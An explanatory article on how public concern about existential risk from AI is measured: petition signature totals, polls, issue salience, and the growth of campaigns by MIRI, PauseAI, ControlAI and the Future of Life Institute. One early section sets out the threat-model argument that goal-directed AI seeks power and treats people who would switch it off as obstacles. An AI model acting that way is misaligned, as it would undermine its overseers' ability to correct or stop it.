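# Public Concern about Existential Risk from AI: Signature Counts, Surveys and Mobilisation

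## What is being counted, and who does the counting

Since 2015, people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it have gathered signatures on open letters and petitions. Their efforts grew quickly from 2023, when leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies began to warn publicly about human extinction. Campaigners and journalists often quote the signature totals as a measure of public concern. Pollsters study the same concern by surveying samples of the population, and protest organisers can count attendance.

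These methods produce very different numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on building the most powerful kind of AI, has 71,390 signatures according to its web page. The blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling had found 64 percent agreement with the demand. The poll covered American adults, so that share would be more than 150 million people, while the signature total is not limited to Americans. Both figures can be accurate, because answering a pollster and signing a statement are different acts. The difference between the number of people who agree with a cause and the number who act for it, called the participation gap, is very large in this case.

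### Superintelligence and existential risk

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The term refers only to ability, so a superintelligence need not be conscious or resemble a person. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade, as the Future of Life Institute tells prospective signers.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) excluded even a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from one. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) divided existential risks into four classes, one of which is extinction. In the other three, humanity survives but never develops its technology fully,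 develops it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches a promising position and later ruins it. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave billions of people alive, for instance under AI control that nobody can reverse.

Researchers who expect extinction mostly have loss of control in mind. They argue that AI will not stop improving at the human level. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the board game Go, at which programs went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. These researchers also argue that a system that can complete long and difficult projects will behave as if it has a goal. It will keep steering events towards one outcome and work around obstacles, much as a chess program does. Developers cannot reliably choose that outcome, because they train a system on its visible behaviour and understand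 little of what goes on inside it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. For almost any goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and controls more resources, so people who try to switch it off are obstacles. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds a six-premise argument around this incentive to seek power. A review for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini also presents a second argument, that human-level AI would quickly lead to far more capable AI and leave little time to correct mistakes. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

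Other researchers reject different steps in this reasoning. Some think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, object to picturing AI as something like a separate species and compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without taking over. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects on society. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes among other things that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first getting its goals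 right. James O'Sullivan (2025) makes a political objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accusing technology leaders of promoting a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep everyone safe from it. Much of the disagreement is now about whether great ability would give AI power over people who have institutions and defences of their own, and faster progress in AI does not settle that by itself.

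Nobody has a scientific method for calculating the existential risk from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, also a prominent computer scientist, considers the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just making a wild guess". They are also guessing at different events, since some mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Polls and petitions have the same problem, so two totals may differ only because one organiser wrote "extinction" and the other wrote "catastrophe".

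### Opinions, priorities, signatures and effort

Suppose a polling firm calls Ruth, a bus driver in Leeds, and asks whether AI could one day threaten human survival. She has seen headlines about it and says yes. Surveys measure opinions like hers. Because the firm also hears from people who answer "no" or "don't know", it can report what share of the population agrees with her, which no petition organiser can do. But Ruth only had to answer a question, and she may not have thought about it before the call.

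Later in the call, the interviewer asks Ruth what the most important problem facing the country is, without reading out a list. She says the health service, and then rents. She does not think of AI. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues, as distinct from which side the person takes. Pollsters measure it by asking an open question like this one or by asking people to rank a list. A list tends to make minor issues seem more important, since it reminds people of things they would not have brought up themselves.

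The following week, Ruth's sister sends her a link to a petition against superintelligence. Ruth enters her name and email address, which takes less than a minute, and the total goes up by one. If her sister had not sent the link, Ruth would have held the same opinion but would not have been counted. The total would also have stayed the same if she had opened the page and thought the demand foolish, because a petition doesn't record disagreement.

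The organisers have Ruth's email address, and they invite her to a march in London. She works that Saturday and the train is expensive, so she stays at home. Organisers, police and reporters measure this last kind of support by turnout, and campaign groups can also count donations or calls to lawmakers. Ruth has said yes to a pollster and signed a petition, but AI was not among the problems she named and she did not march. Each of those records is correct, but a journalist who had only one of them could describe her as alarmed or indifferent, depending on which one.

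Not everybody takes these steps in order. A computer scientist may think about the danger every day and still refuse to sign a petition because she dislikes the remedy it proposes. Somebody else may join a march to keep a friend company. So many signatures on a petition do not guarantee a large march, and a small march is poor evidence about how many people are worried.

### Open letters, petitions and pledges

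An open letter is a public statement whose weight comes largely from the named people who sign it. A petition is a request to those in power that anyone may sign, and its weight comes largely from the number of signatures. If a thousand unknown people withdrew from an open letter, few readers would notice, but the loss of its two most famous scientists would make the news. If people withdrew from a petition with no celebrities on it, only the number who left would matter.

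In practice campaigners mix the two. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the autumn of 2025, calls the Statement on Superintelligence an "open letter" with over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the political left and right. Yet anyone may sign the statement, and the Future of Life Institute's total of 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures from what it calls "the same petition" by the campaign group Ekō. The statement therefore relies both on prominent names, as an open letter does, and on the number of signatures, as a petition does. Adding Ekō's signatures to the institute's total would count those 5,000 twice.

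A pledge is a promise to do something later, such as attend a march. Online, it can look just like a petition, with a box for a name and a running total underneath. The total counts intentions, so someone who pledges to attend a march raises it that day even if they later stay at home. Only a count of the people who turn up can show how many pledges were kept.

### The organisations behind the totals

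Six organisations collect or publish most of the counts that matter here.

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that dates from 2014, campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology and runs the Statement on Superintelligence.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
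- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began with technical research, as it explains in MIRI's *Why AI Safety?*, and now urges governments to halt the development of superintelligence.
- PauseAI is a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023 to seek a pause in the training of the most powerful systems.
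- ControlAI is a campaign group that lobbies politicians and the public against superintelligence.
- Ekō is an online petition group whose campaigns mostly concern the conduct of large companies.

The first five exist wholly or partly to persuade people that advanced AI is dangerous. PauseAI's web page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* collects scientists' warnings, and ControlAI's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) attacks OpenAI over reports that it had dismantled the team that judged whether its systems were too dangerous. None of the six is a polling firm, though some pay for polls, and all would rather announce a high number than a low one. That preference is a reason to ask who checked each total and how, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

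The Future of Life Institute is also open about using its total to persuade. Its stated aim is to "create common knowledge" that more and more specialists and prominent people are against hurrying towards superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A scientist who privately favours a ban may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of names can remove that fear. The total may therefore change what readers take it to measure.

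### From a total to a conclusion

A little arithmetic shows how much a signature total leaves open. Suppose that *R* people see a request to sign, that a share *a* of them agree with it, and that a share *s* of those who agree go on to sign. If nobody signs twice and nobody signs without agreeing, the number of signatures is

*N* = *R* × *a* × *s*.

If one million people see the request, 20 percent agree and 35 percent of those sign, the organisers collect 70,000 signatures. They collect the same number if ten million people see it, 70 percent agree and 1 percent of those sign. The totals match even though the first petition has the support of an eager minority and the second has the support of a majority who rarely sign. FLI's signature page displays *N*, the number of signatures, but not the other three quantities. Readers usually want to know *a*, the share of people who agree, which surveys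 are designed to estimate.

Even an exact value for *a* would measure only agreement with a particular text. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced the statement, lists economic displacement as the first concern and puts civil liberties and national security ahead of extinction. A translator who fears for her income and a physicist who fears human extinction can both sign in good faith, and each adds one to the total. When an organisation announces that *N* people have signed, what can a reader reasonably infer about how many people are worried, what they are worried about, and what they would do about it?

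## How AI safety campaigners came to seek public support

For most of its history, the AI safety field asked little of the public. A small community of researchers worked on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. When they tried to persuade anyone, it was usually other scientists, donors, company executives or officials. Several of the same people now publish petitions, brief legislators and speak at marches. The large signature totals resulted from this change, so the reasons for it help explain what campaigners want the totals for.

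### Why the field kept to itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent being would also be a more moral one. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. At that time, a large part of its work was public outreach, including a conference called the Singularity Summit.

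MIRI began cutting its public outreach in mid-2012, when it decided to negotiate the sale of the Singularity Summit, according to its *2013 in Review*. Just after the sale, MIRI (2013) announced a decision to "put less effort into public outreach" and do mathematical research instead. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014) left most outreach to research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and writers such as James Barrat.

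Effective altruists had a more general reason for caution, which was that an idea can lose detail as it spreads. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, a May 2017 post from the Centre for Effective Altruism, ranks ways of spreading an idea by how much of the detail survives. A long conversation ranks well because the speaker can cover many ideas, explain them in depth, hear objections and talk to somebody open to changing their mind, while a political argument on Twitter offers none of these.

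The movement had learned this from "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Newspapers reduced a philosopher's 15-page paper on the subject to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." People who first meet an idea in a crude form may reject it for good, so publicity can win supporters now but leave fewer to be won later. The post was about effective altruism as a whole, but the argument for AI risk also has many steps that a headline leaves out.

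Some insiders also feared that public attention might start a race to build superintelligence, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer. They had some grounds for this fear, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of existential risk from AI, also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

By then, people who feared AI and people who built it often knew each other well. In August 2022, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists who belonged to one community and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that because people who worried about AI had started the best AI companies for reasons of safety. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early example of such a founder.

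Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons people in the field gave for not even trying to slow the technology down. They argued that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. They also argued that it would offend friends at AI companies whose goodwill might matter later, and that it would require convincing an enormous number of people when campaigners could barely convince AI professors.

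Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought the field was applying a double standard by tackling huge technical obstacles with enthusiasm while treating political obstacles as a reason to give up. Yet societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries barely pursue human cloning, though Grace knew of no explicit agreement among them not to. If most people came to regard advanced AI as dangerous, that would affect which jobs engineers took, what companies allowed and which laws passed, even without a world government.

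*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* is a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field debates. One member recalled that most people who worried about AI had at first expected a sudden jump to superintelligence, which would leave no time for public opinion to have an effect. Another pointed out that for 15 years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI. A third, who builds information websites about AI safety, said that the field's thinkers had sometimes actively discouraged broad outreach. *The EA consensus is roughly that being blunt about AI risks* records another reason for holding back, that bluntness "would cause social havoc", and a commenter there called this attitude patronising.

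There were exceptions, such as Rob Miles, who started a YouTube channel about AI safety in 2017, and Kelsey Piper, who began covering the subject for Vox in 2018. *The Social Alignment Problem* argued that the field had given up on the public before seriously trying to reach it. That criticism seems fair, because most of the objections to public outreach were predictions, and hardly anybody had run a campaign that could test them.

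### The turn in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 the following March. Within weeks the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. His article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. In May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, which the heads of three leading AI companies signed.

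MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the institute's response in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI had already concluded in 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-4 and its predecessor were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which suggested that less time remained. The public and policymakers were also more receptive to the argument about extinction than MIRI had expected. In 2023 Bourgon attended a Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

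MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse. Despair about the research contributed to this decision as much as hope about the public did, and a group with more faith in its technical work could have seen the same events and kept research first.

One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed in the same document, and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research. The colleague argued that government advisers and company decision-makers lacked solid technical arguments more than the public lacked philosophical ones, and expected influencing AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

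Joep Meindertsma moved faster than MIRI, putting his job as head of a software firm on hold and gathering supporters on the chat platform Discord. He founded PauseAI in May 2023, and the group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volunteers, most of whom had never organised anything before, then started groups in their own countries, where they handed out leaflets and contacted politicians. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

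ControlAI concentrated on briefing legislators directly. Connor Leahy, like MIRI, started in technical research and moved into politics. He co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022. In autumn 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, he worked with ControlAI to press governments for a pause. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

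MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy that May to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Its main audience was policymakers, but MIRI also needed public support because elected politicians want to please their voters. It planned a short book for general readers, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

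In its 2024 strategy, MIRI ruled out investing in protests, which it did not consider one of its strengths. But Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, and MIRI now asks visitors to its website to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington.

### Unions, churches and online creators

By 2025 some campaigners doubted that warnings of extinction could turn attention into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen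 messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children also ranked high, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and nothing in their experience resembles an AI takeover. The 1983 film *The Day After* did affect public opinion about nuclear war, but Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions of people then alive remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

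The test only compares messages with each other, so a theme could come last and still move people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one could distort its average. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health. Even the winning theme had a weakness, because people in focus groups who feared for their jobs tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the danger with politics.

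Campaigners widened their coalition. More than forty organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Religious endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed the declaration, as did the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation.

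Campaigners also met politicians and trained online creators. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading figure on the American left, at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Prominent people on both the left and the right had already signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. Akshyae Singh started the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that helps creators explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organised the San Francisco protest where Soares spoke.

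PauseAI also changed its approach. In 2026 it ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which started with employment and moved on to extinction. Its French chapter brought in six partner organisations and held demonstrations in three cities.

### Budgets and campaign money

Opponents of regulation have far more money. Venture capitalists and AI executives back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By the spring of the 2026 midterm campaign, the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer. Trippenbach and colleagues see the cryptocurrency industry as the model for such groups, since it had already shown that campaign money could win political support for a young technology.

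PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, under one percent of the lower figure. At first it relied almost entirely on volunteers, and it could later afford two contractors. From December 2025 a small paid team under Maxime Fournes, who had worked in machine learning for about ten years, replaced a leadership group of around twenty people. By the middle of 2026 PauseAI counted more than fifteen national groups and about 200 volunteer applications a month. The French chapter had over a hundred paying members and its own paid staff.

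But in June 2026 PauseAI appealed to donors, warning that its funds would last only until October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned, and it described what it could do with $3.5 million. One reader asked online whether PauseAI had told its local organisers that the central office might close. Another complained that PauseAI had left out its shared history with PauseAI US, and PauseAI promised to say more later.

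MIRI was more financially secure, with about two years of reserves, according to a summary of *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). That year it planned its first fundraising campaign in five years. American tax law limits how much political work a charity like MIRI may do, so it cooperates with groups that can campaign more freely.

### Quiet influence or public pressure

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks that a popular movement could waste the field's best assets, which are the credibility of experts who warn about AI and most people's vague support for regulation. After a clumsy campaign, he argues, officials might stop treating the experts as neutral, and regulation might become one more issue on which voters follow their party.

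The insiders have also had successes that did not require a mass movement. One participant in the *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* discussion rejected the question in its title. He credited twenty years of groundwork for the famous names on the extinction statement and the sympathetic press coverage. The British government was also spending millions on AI safety.

Critics reply that insiders helped create the problem. The companies now racing to build superintelligence grew partly out of the safety community, which makes outsiders suspicious. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared this to a world in which people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies. He was one of 17 experts who answered a survey about the field's mistakes around 2024. Among the most common complaints were that the field was too insular and relied too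 much on theoretical arguments.

Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that campaigners should seek public support because Congress will legislate on AI in any event, and the law will reflect the wishes of whichever organised groups turn up. Private persuasion has a limit because a convinced politician may still see no advantage in acting. In Brussels in February 2026, for example, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position and asked for more public support. This is evidence for McCoy's view, though politicians may also ask for more public support as a polite way of declining.

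Even people who want a public campaign disagree about when to start one. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* calls PauseAI "a mixed bag" and warns that acting too early could do great harm. A protest is meant to show people who worry privately that others share their concern, but if very few come, it may convince them that they are alone. PauseAI answers that a movement takes years to build, so organisers must have local groups and trained volunteers in place before a shocking event suddenly makes politicians willing to act.

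Another objection to mass campaigning is that frightened people may turn violent. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn" the laboratories "down". He said he regretted the words.

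Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack on Altman's home, arguing that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. Climate campaigners have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect. One attack can't settle the question, but people could still have read about existential risk from AI online if campaigners had stayed silent.

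### One warning or many grievances

Campaigners who agree on going public disagree about what to say. MIRI wants to talk plainly about extinction and little else. Advisers told its staff to be more diplomatic and save their credibility for small, realistic requests. MIRI answered that many other groups already took that approach, and that many people in those groups privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. It also thinks that audiences recognise political manoeuvring and have become numb to it.

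MIRI's main argument is that legislators usually compromise, and a compromise on superintelligence could leave everybody dead. MIRI believes they will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that the danger includes their own children. A voter who wants a data centre moved out of the neighbourhood gives legislators no reason to sign a worldwide treaty.

Leicht has a similar fear about a broad coalition, which he expects to become an "omnicause", a movement about everything. Its members would push for measures that excite crowds, such as a ban on new data centres or a child safety law. Legislators could grant those demands without restricting the development of superintelligence.

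Sherman, who now runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, shares MIRI's main worry but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and the teenage child spends hours with a chatbot. Sherman would start with those worries and reach the subject of extinction by what he calls "side roads". McCoy argues that job losses and surveillance have the same cause, a small group of unaccountable investors and executives with too much power. Transformer replies to Leicht that the public already ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, so a coalition can hardly push it further down.

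The two sides could settle part of this by finding out whether people who join out of concern for their jobs or their children come to support limits on superintelligence. PauseAI saw a hopeful sign at a London march in February 2026, which it organised with groups that oppose present-day harms from AI. It reported that, in an assembly after the march, people who had come because of those harms also began to favour a pause. But people who march and then stay for an assembly are unusually committed, and the account comes from one of the organisers. Nobody has shown that the same change happens among teachers whose union endorses a declaration.

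### Is the movement manufactured?

Some opponents say that a few rich donors created public concern about AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise the risks as "propaganda" and blamed "unaccountable dark money", meaning political spending from undisclosed sources. Eastman (2026) made a similar charge on a conservative blog, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, after marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic that September. The T-shirts and robots show that the marches were planned, as most marches are.

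Effective altruists paid for much early AI safety research, and Transformer reports that many leading figures in the field still share donors and speak at the same conferences. PauseAI told donors in 2026 that it never again wanted to be one grant away from closing, so a few people's decisions could determine whether it survived. Campaigners also train online creators to spread the message, so some videos about AI risk are less spontaneous than they look.

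PauseAI's leaders stress that they have had little money and that volunteers have done much of the work. The group came within four months of running out of money, which a rich donor secretly trying to manufacture a mass movement probably wouldn't have let happen. The AI industry also pays to influence the public, and on a much larger scale, judging by Leading the Future.

Donors did not invent the public's dislike of AI either. In an NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI less favourably on balance than ICE, the country's unpopular immigration enforcement agency. But those voters may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or chatbots. Extinction ranks low when the public weighs it against other worries, and a small, closely connected community has spent two decades developing and promoting the argument that AI could cause it. It is therefore more plausible that outside money made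 the extinction warning prominent than that it created the wider unease about AI.

Neither finding shows that the people who sign are insincere. Money mostly affects how many people see a petition, so a donor who pays for more publicity can increase the number of signatures without changing the share of people who agree with the petition.

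## The mass petitions and how many people have signed them

Since 2023, campaigners have asked the general public to sign at least five prominent statements about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute organised two of them, the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Its *FLI Open Letters* page gives the pause letter's signature total. Visitors to ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* can sign a short text about human extinction. Ekō's *The Human Statement* is a public petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which itself accepts endorsements only from organisations and prominent people. The newest of the five, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, comes from the Center for AI Safety and a group of YouTube creators.

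| Statement | Opened | Demand | Organiser | Latest count | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | March 2023 | AI labs should "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 | May 30, 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Future of Life Institute | 71,390, including 5,000 from Ekō | July 26, 2026 |
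| Open statement on AI risk | By February 2026 | The signer's government should "immediately introduce binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models" | ControlAI | More than 200,000 | February 25, 2026 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (prominent people and organisations only) | March 2026 | 33 principles, one of which is a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Future of Life Institute and partners | 908 people and 313 organisations | December 5, 2026 |
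| The Human Statement (public petition for the declaration) | 2026 | "Powerful AI must remain under meaningful human control" | Ekō | 340,000 | September 4, 2026 |
| Team Human | Autumn 2026 | "a global slowdown through international agreements" | Center for AI Safety and online creators | No count on the sign-up form | October 4, 2026 |

The four public totals add up to about 643,000 signatures, but some people must have signed more than one statement. A duplicate filter like the one the Future of Life Institute uses can catch a person who signs the same letter twice, but not someone who signs statements from different organisers. Leaving aside Team Human and anyone who signed after the dates in the table, the number of different people is between 340,000, if everyone who signed the three smaller statements also signed Ekō's, and 643,000, if nobody signed more than one. Even the higher figure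 is less than one person in ten thousand worldwide.

The petition with the most signatures also has the mildest text. Someone could sign it because they want humans to keep control of powerful AI, without believing that AI might kill everyone or even that superintelligence is possible.

### From research priorities to a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's first open letter about AI, in 2015, encouraged research into how society could enjoy the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. It did not call for any work to stop, and it has 11,251 signatures. Soon afterwards the institute published a letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. That letter concerned a new kind of arms race rather than the end of civilisation, and it has 34,378 signatures, 2,568 more than the pause letter.

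The pause letter appeared about a week after GPT-4 and called for a pause in training anything more powerful than that model. Nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute. The letter warned of AI-generated propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over society. Besides the pause, people who signed were endorsing its recommendations for independent audits, government tracking of large pools of computing power and public money for technical safety research.

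The best-known signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. But the press focused on Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and started his own AI company the same year. The New York Times headline was "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.", and the Guardian's also began with his name. As a result, many readers came to know the letter as one billionaire's project, though thousands of academics and professionals had signed it.

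Several people with strong views about AI disliked the letter. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite moratorium and expected that making superintelligence safe might take decades. Bill Gates did not sign either, saying that he didn't see how asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Timnit Gebru, who studies the present-day harms of AI, and others objected that the letter promoted science-fiction scenarios and drew attention away from those harms. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The signature total therefore leaves out some people who were worried about AI but disagreed with the letter, including Yudkowsky and Gebru.

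The institute still invites visitors to sign the pause letter, but nobody can now carry out its request as written, because companies have long since trained far more powerful systems than GPT-4. People who signed in the first weeks were asking for something the laboratories could have done immediately, whereas people who sign today are presumably expressing general support for slowing down.

### A prohibition with two conditions

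The Statement on Superintelligence came out on October 22, 2025, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures. The statement's demand is one thirty-word sentence below a short paragraph of context, whereas the pause letter made a long argument.

The pause would have stopped the next big training run at every leading laboratory for six months, or longer if extended. thezvi describes it as a call for "prior restraint", meaning that companies could not develop new frontier models as they pleased. The prohibition has no end date, but it applies only to superintelligence, so companies could keep training and selling AI that falls short of it. The statement does not specify how a company would know before a training run that the result would be superintelligent. It also does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, whereas the pause letter was addressed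 directly to AI laboratories.

The first condition requires scientists to agree broadly that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, so one optimistic company could not satisfy it alone. The second condition, strong public support, is more unusual because it makes public opinion part of the demand. The statement sets no threshold for that support, and a government could try to settle the matter with a poll, an election or a referendum.

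The institute released its own poll alongside the statement to argue that the public had not given its consent. Only 5 percent of the Americans polled supported the existing, largely unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who don't support the existing approach may not all oppose a race.

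Supporters disagree about what to call the demand. The Future of Life Institute announced it as a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. Russell, one of the first signers, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. His reading is reasonable, since a company could in principle meet the conditions. But nobody knows how to meet the first one, so for now the demand would work as a ban.

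The institute recruited a much wider group of prominent people than it had in 2023. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton joined them. The political figures included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The institute's announcement does not mention Musk. The list is too varied for any single name to dominate it, and it includes people from both sides of American politics.

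The statement received worldwide coverage, and the institute listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post among the outlets that reported it. Some journalists made extinction the main story, as in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. But the sentence that people sign doesn't mention extinction, which appears only in the context paragraph, as the last concern listed. Someone who had read only that headline could easily think that 71,390 people had signed a warning about extinction.

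### Extinction in the text, or only human control

ControlAI's is the only one of the five public statements that mentions human extinction in the text people sign, so its total of more than 200,000 signatures is the best available figure for how many people have signed a mass statement about extinction from AI. That total is rounded and dates from February 2026, and the real figure may now be a good deal higher. The statement first cites warnings of extinction from Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and the heads of the biggest AI companies. It then calls on "my government" to act, so signers in Canada and Japan address different governments with the same text.

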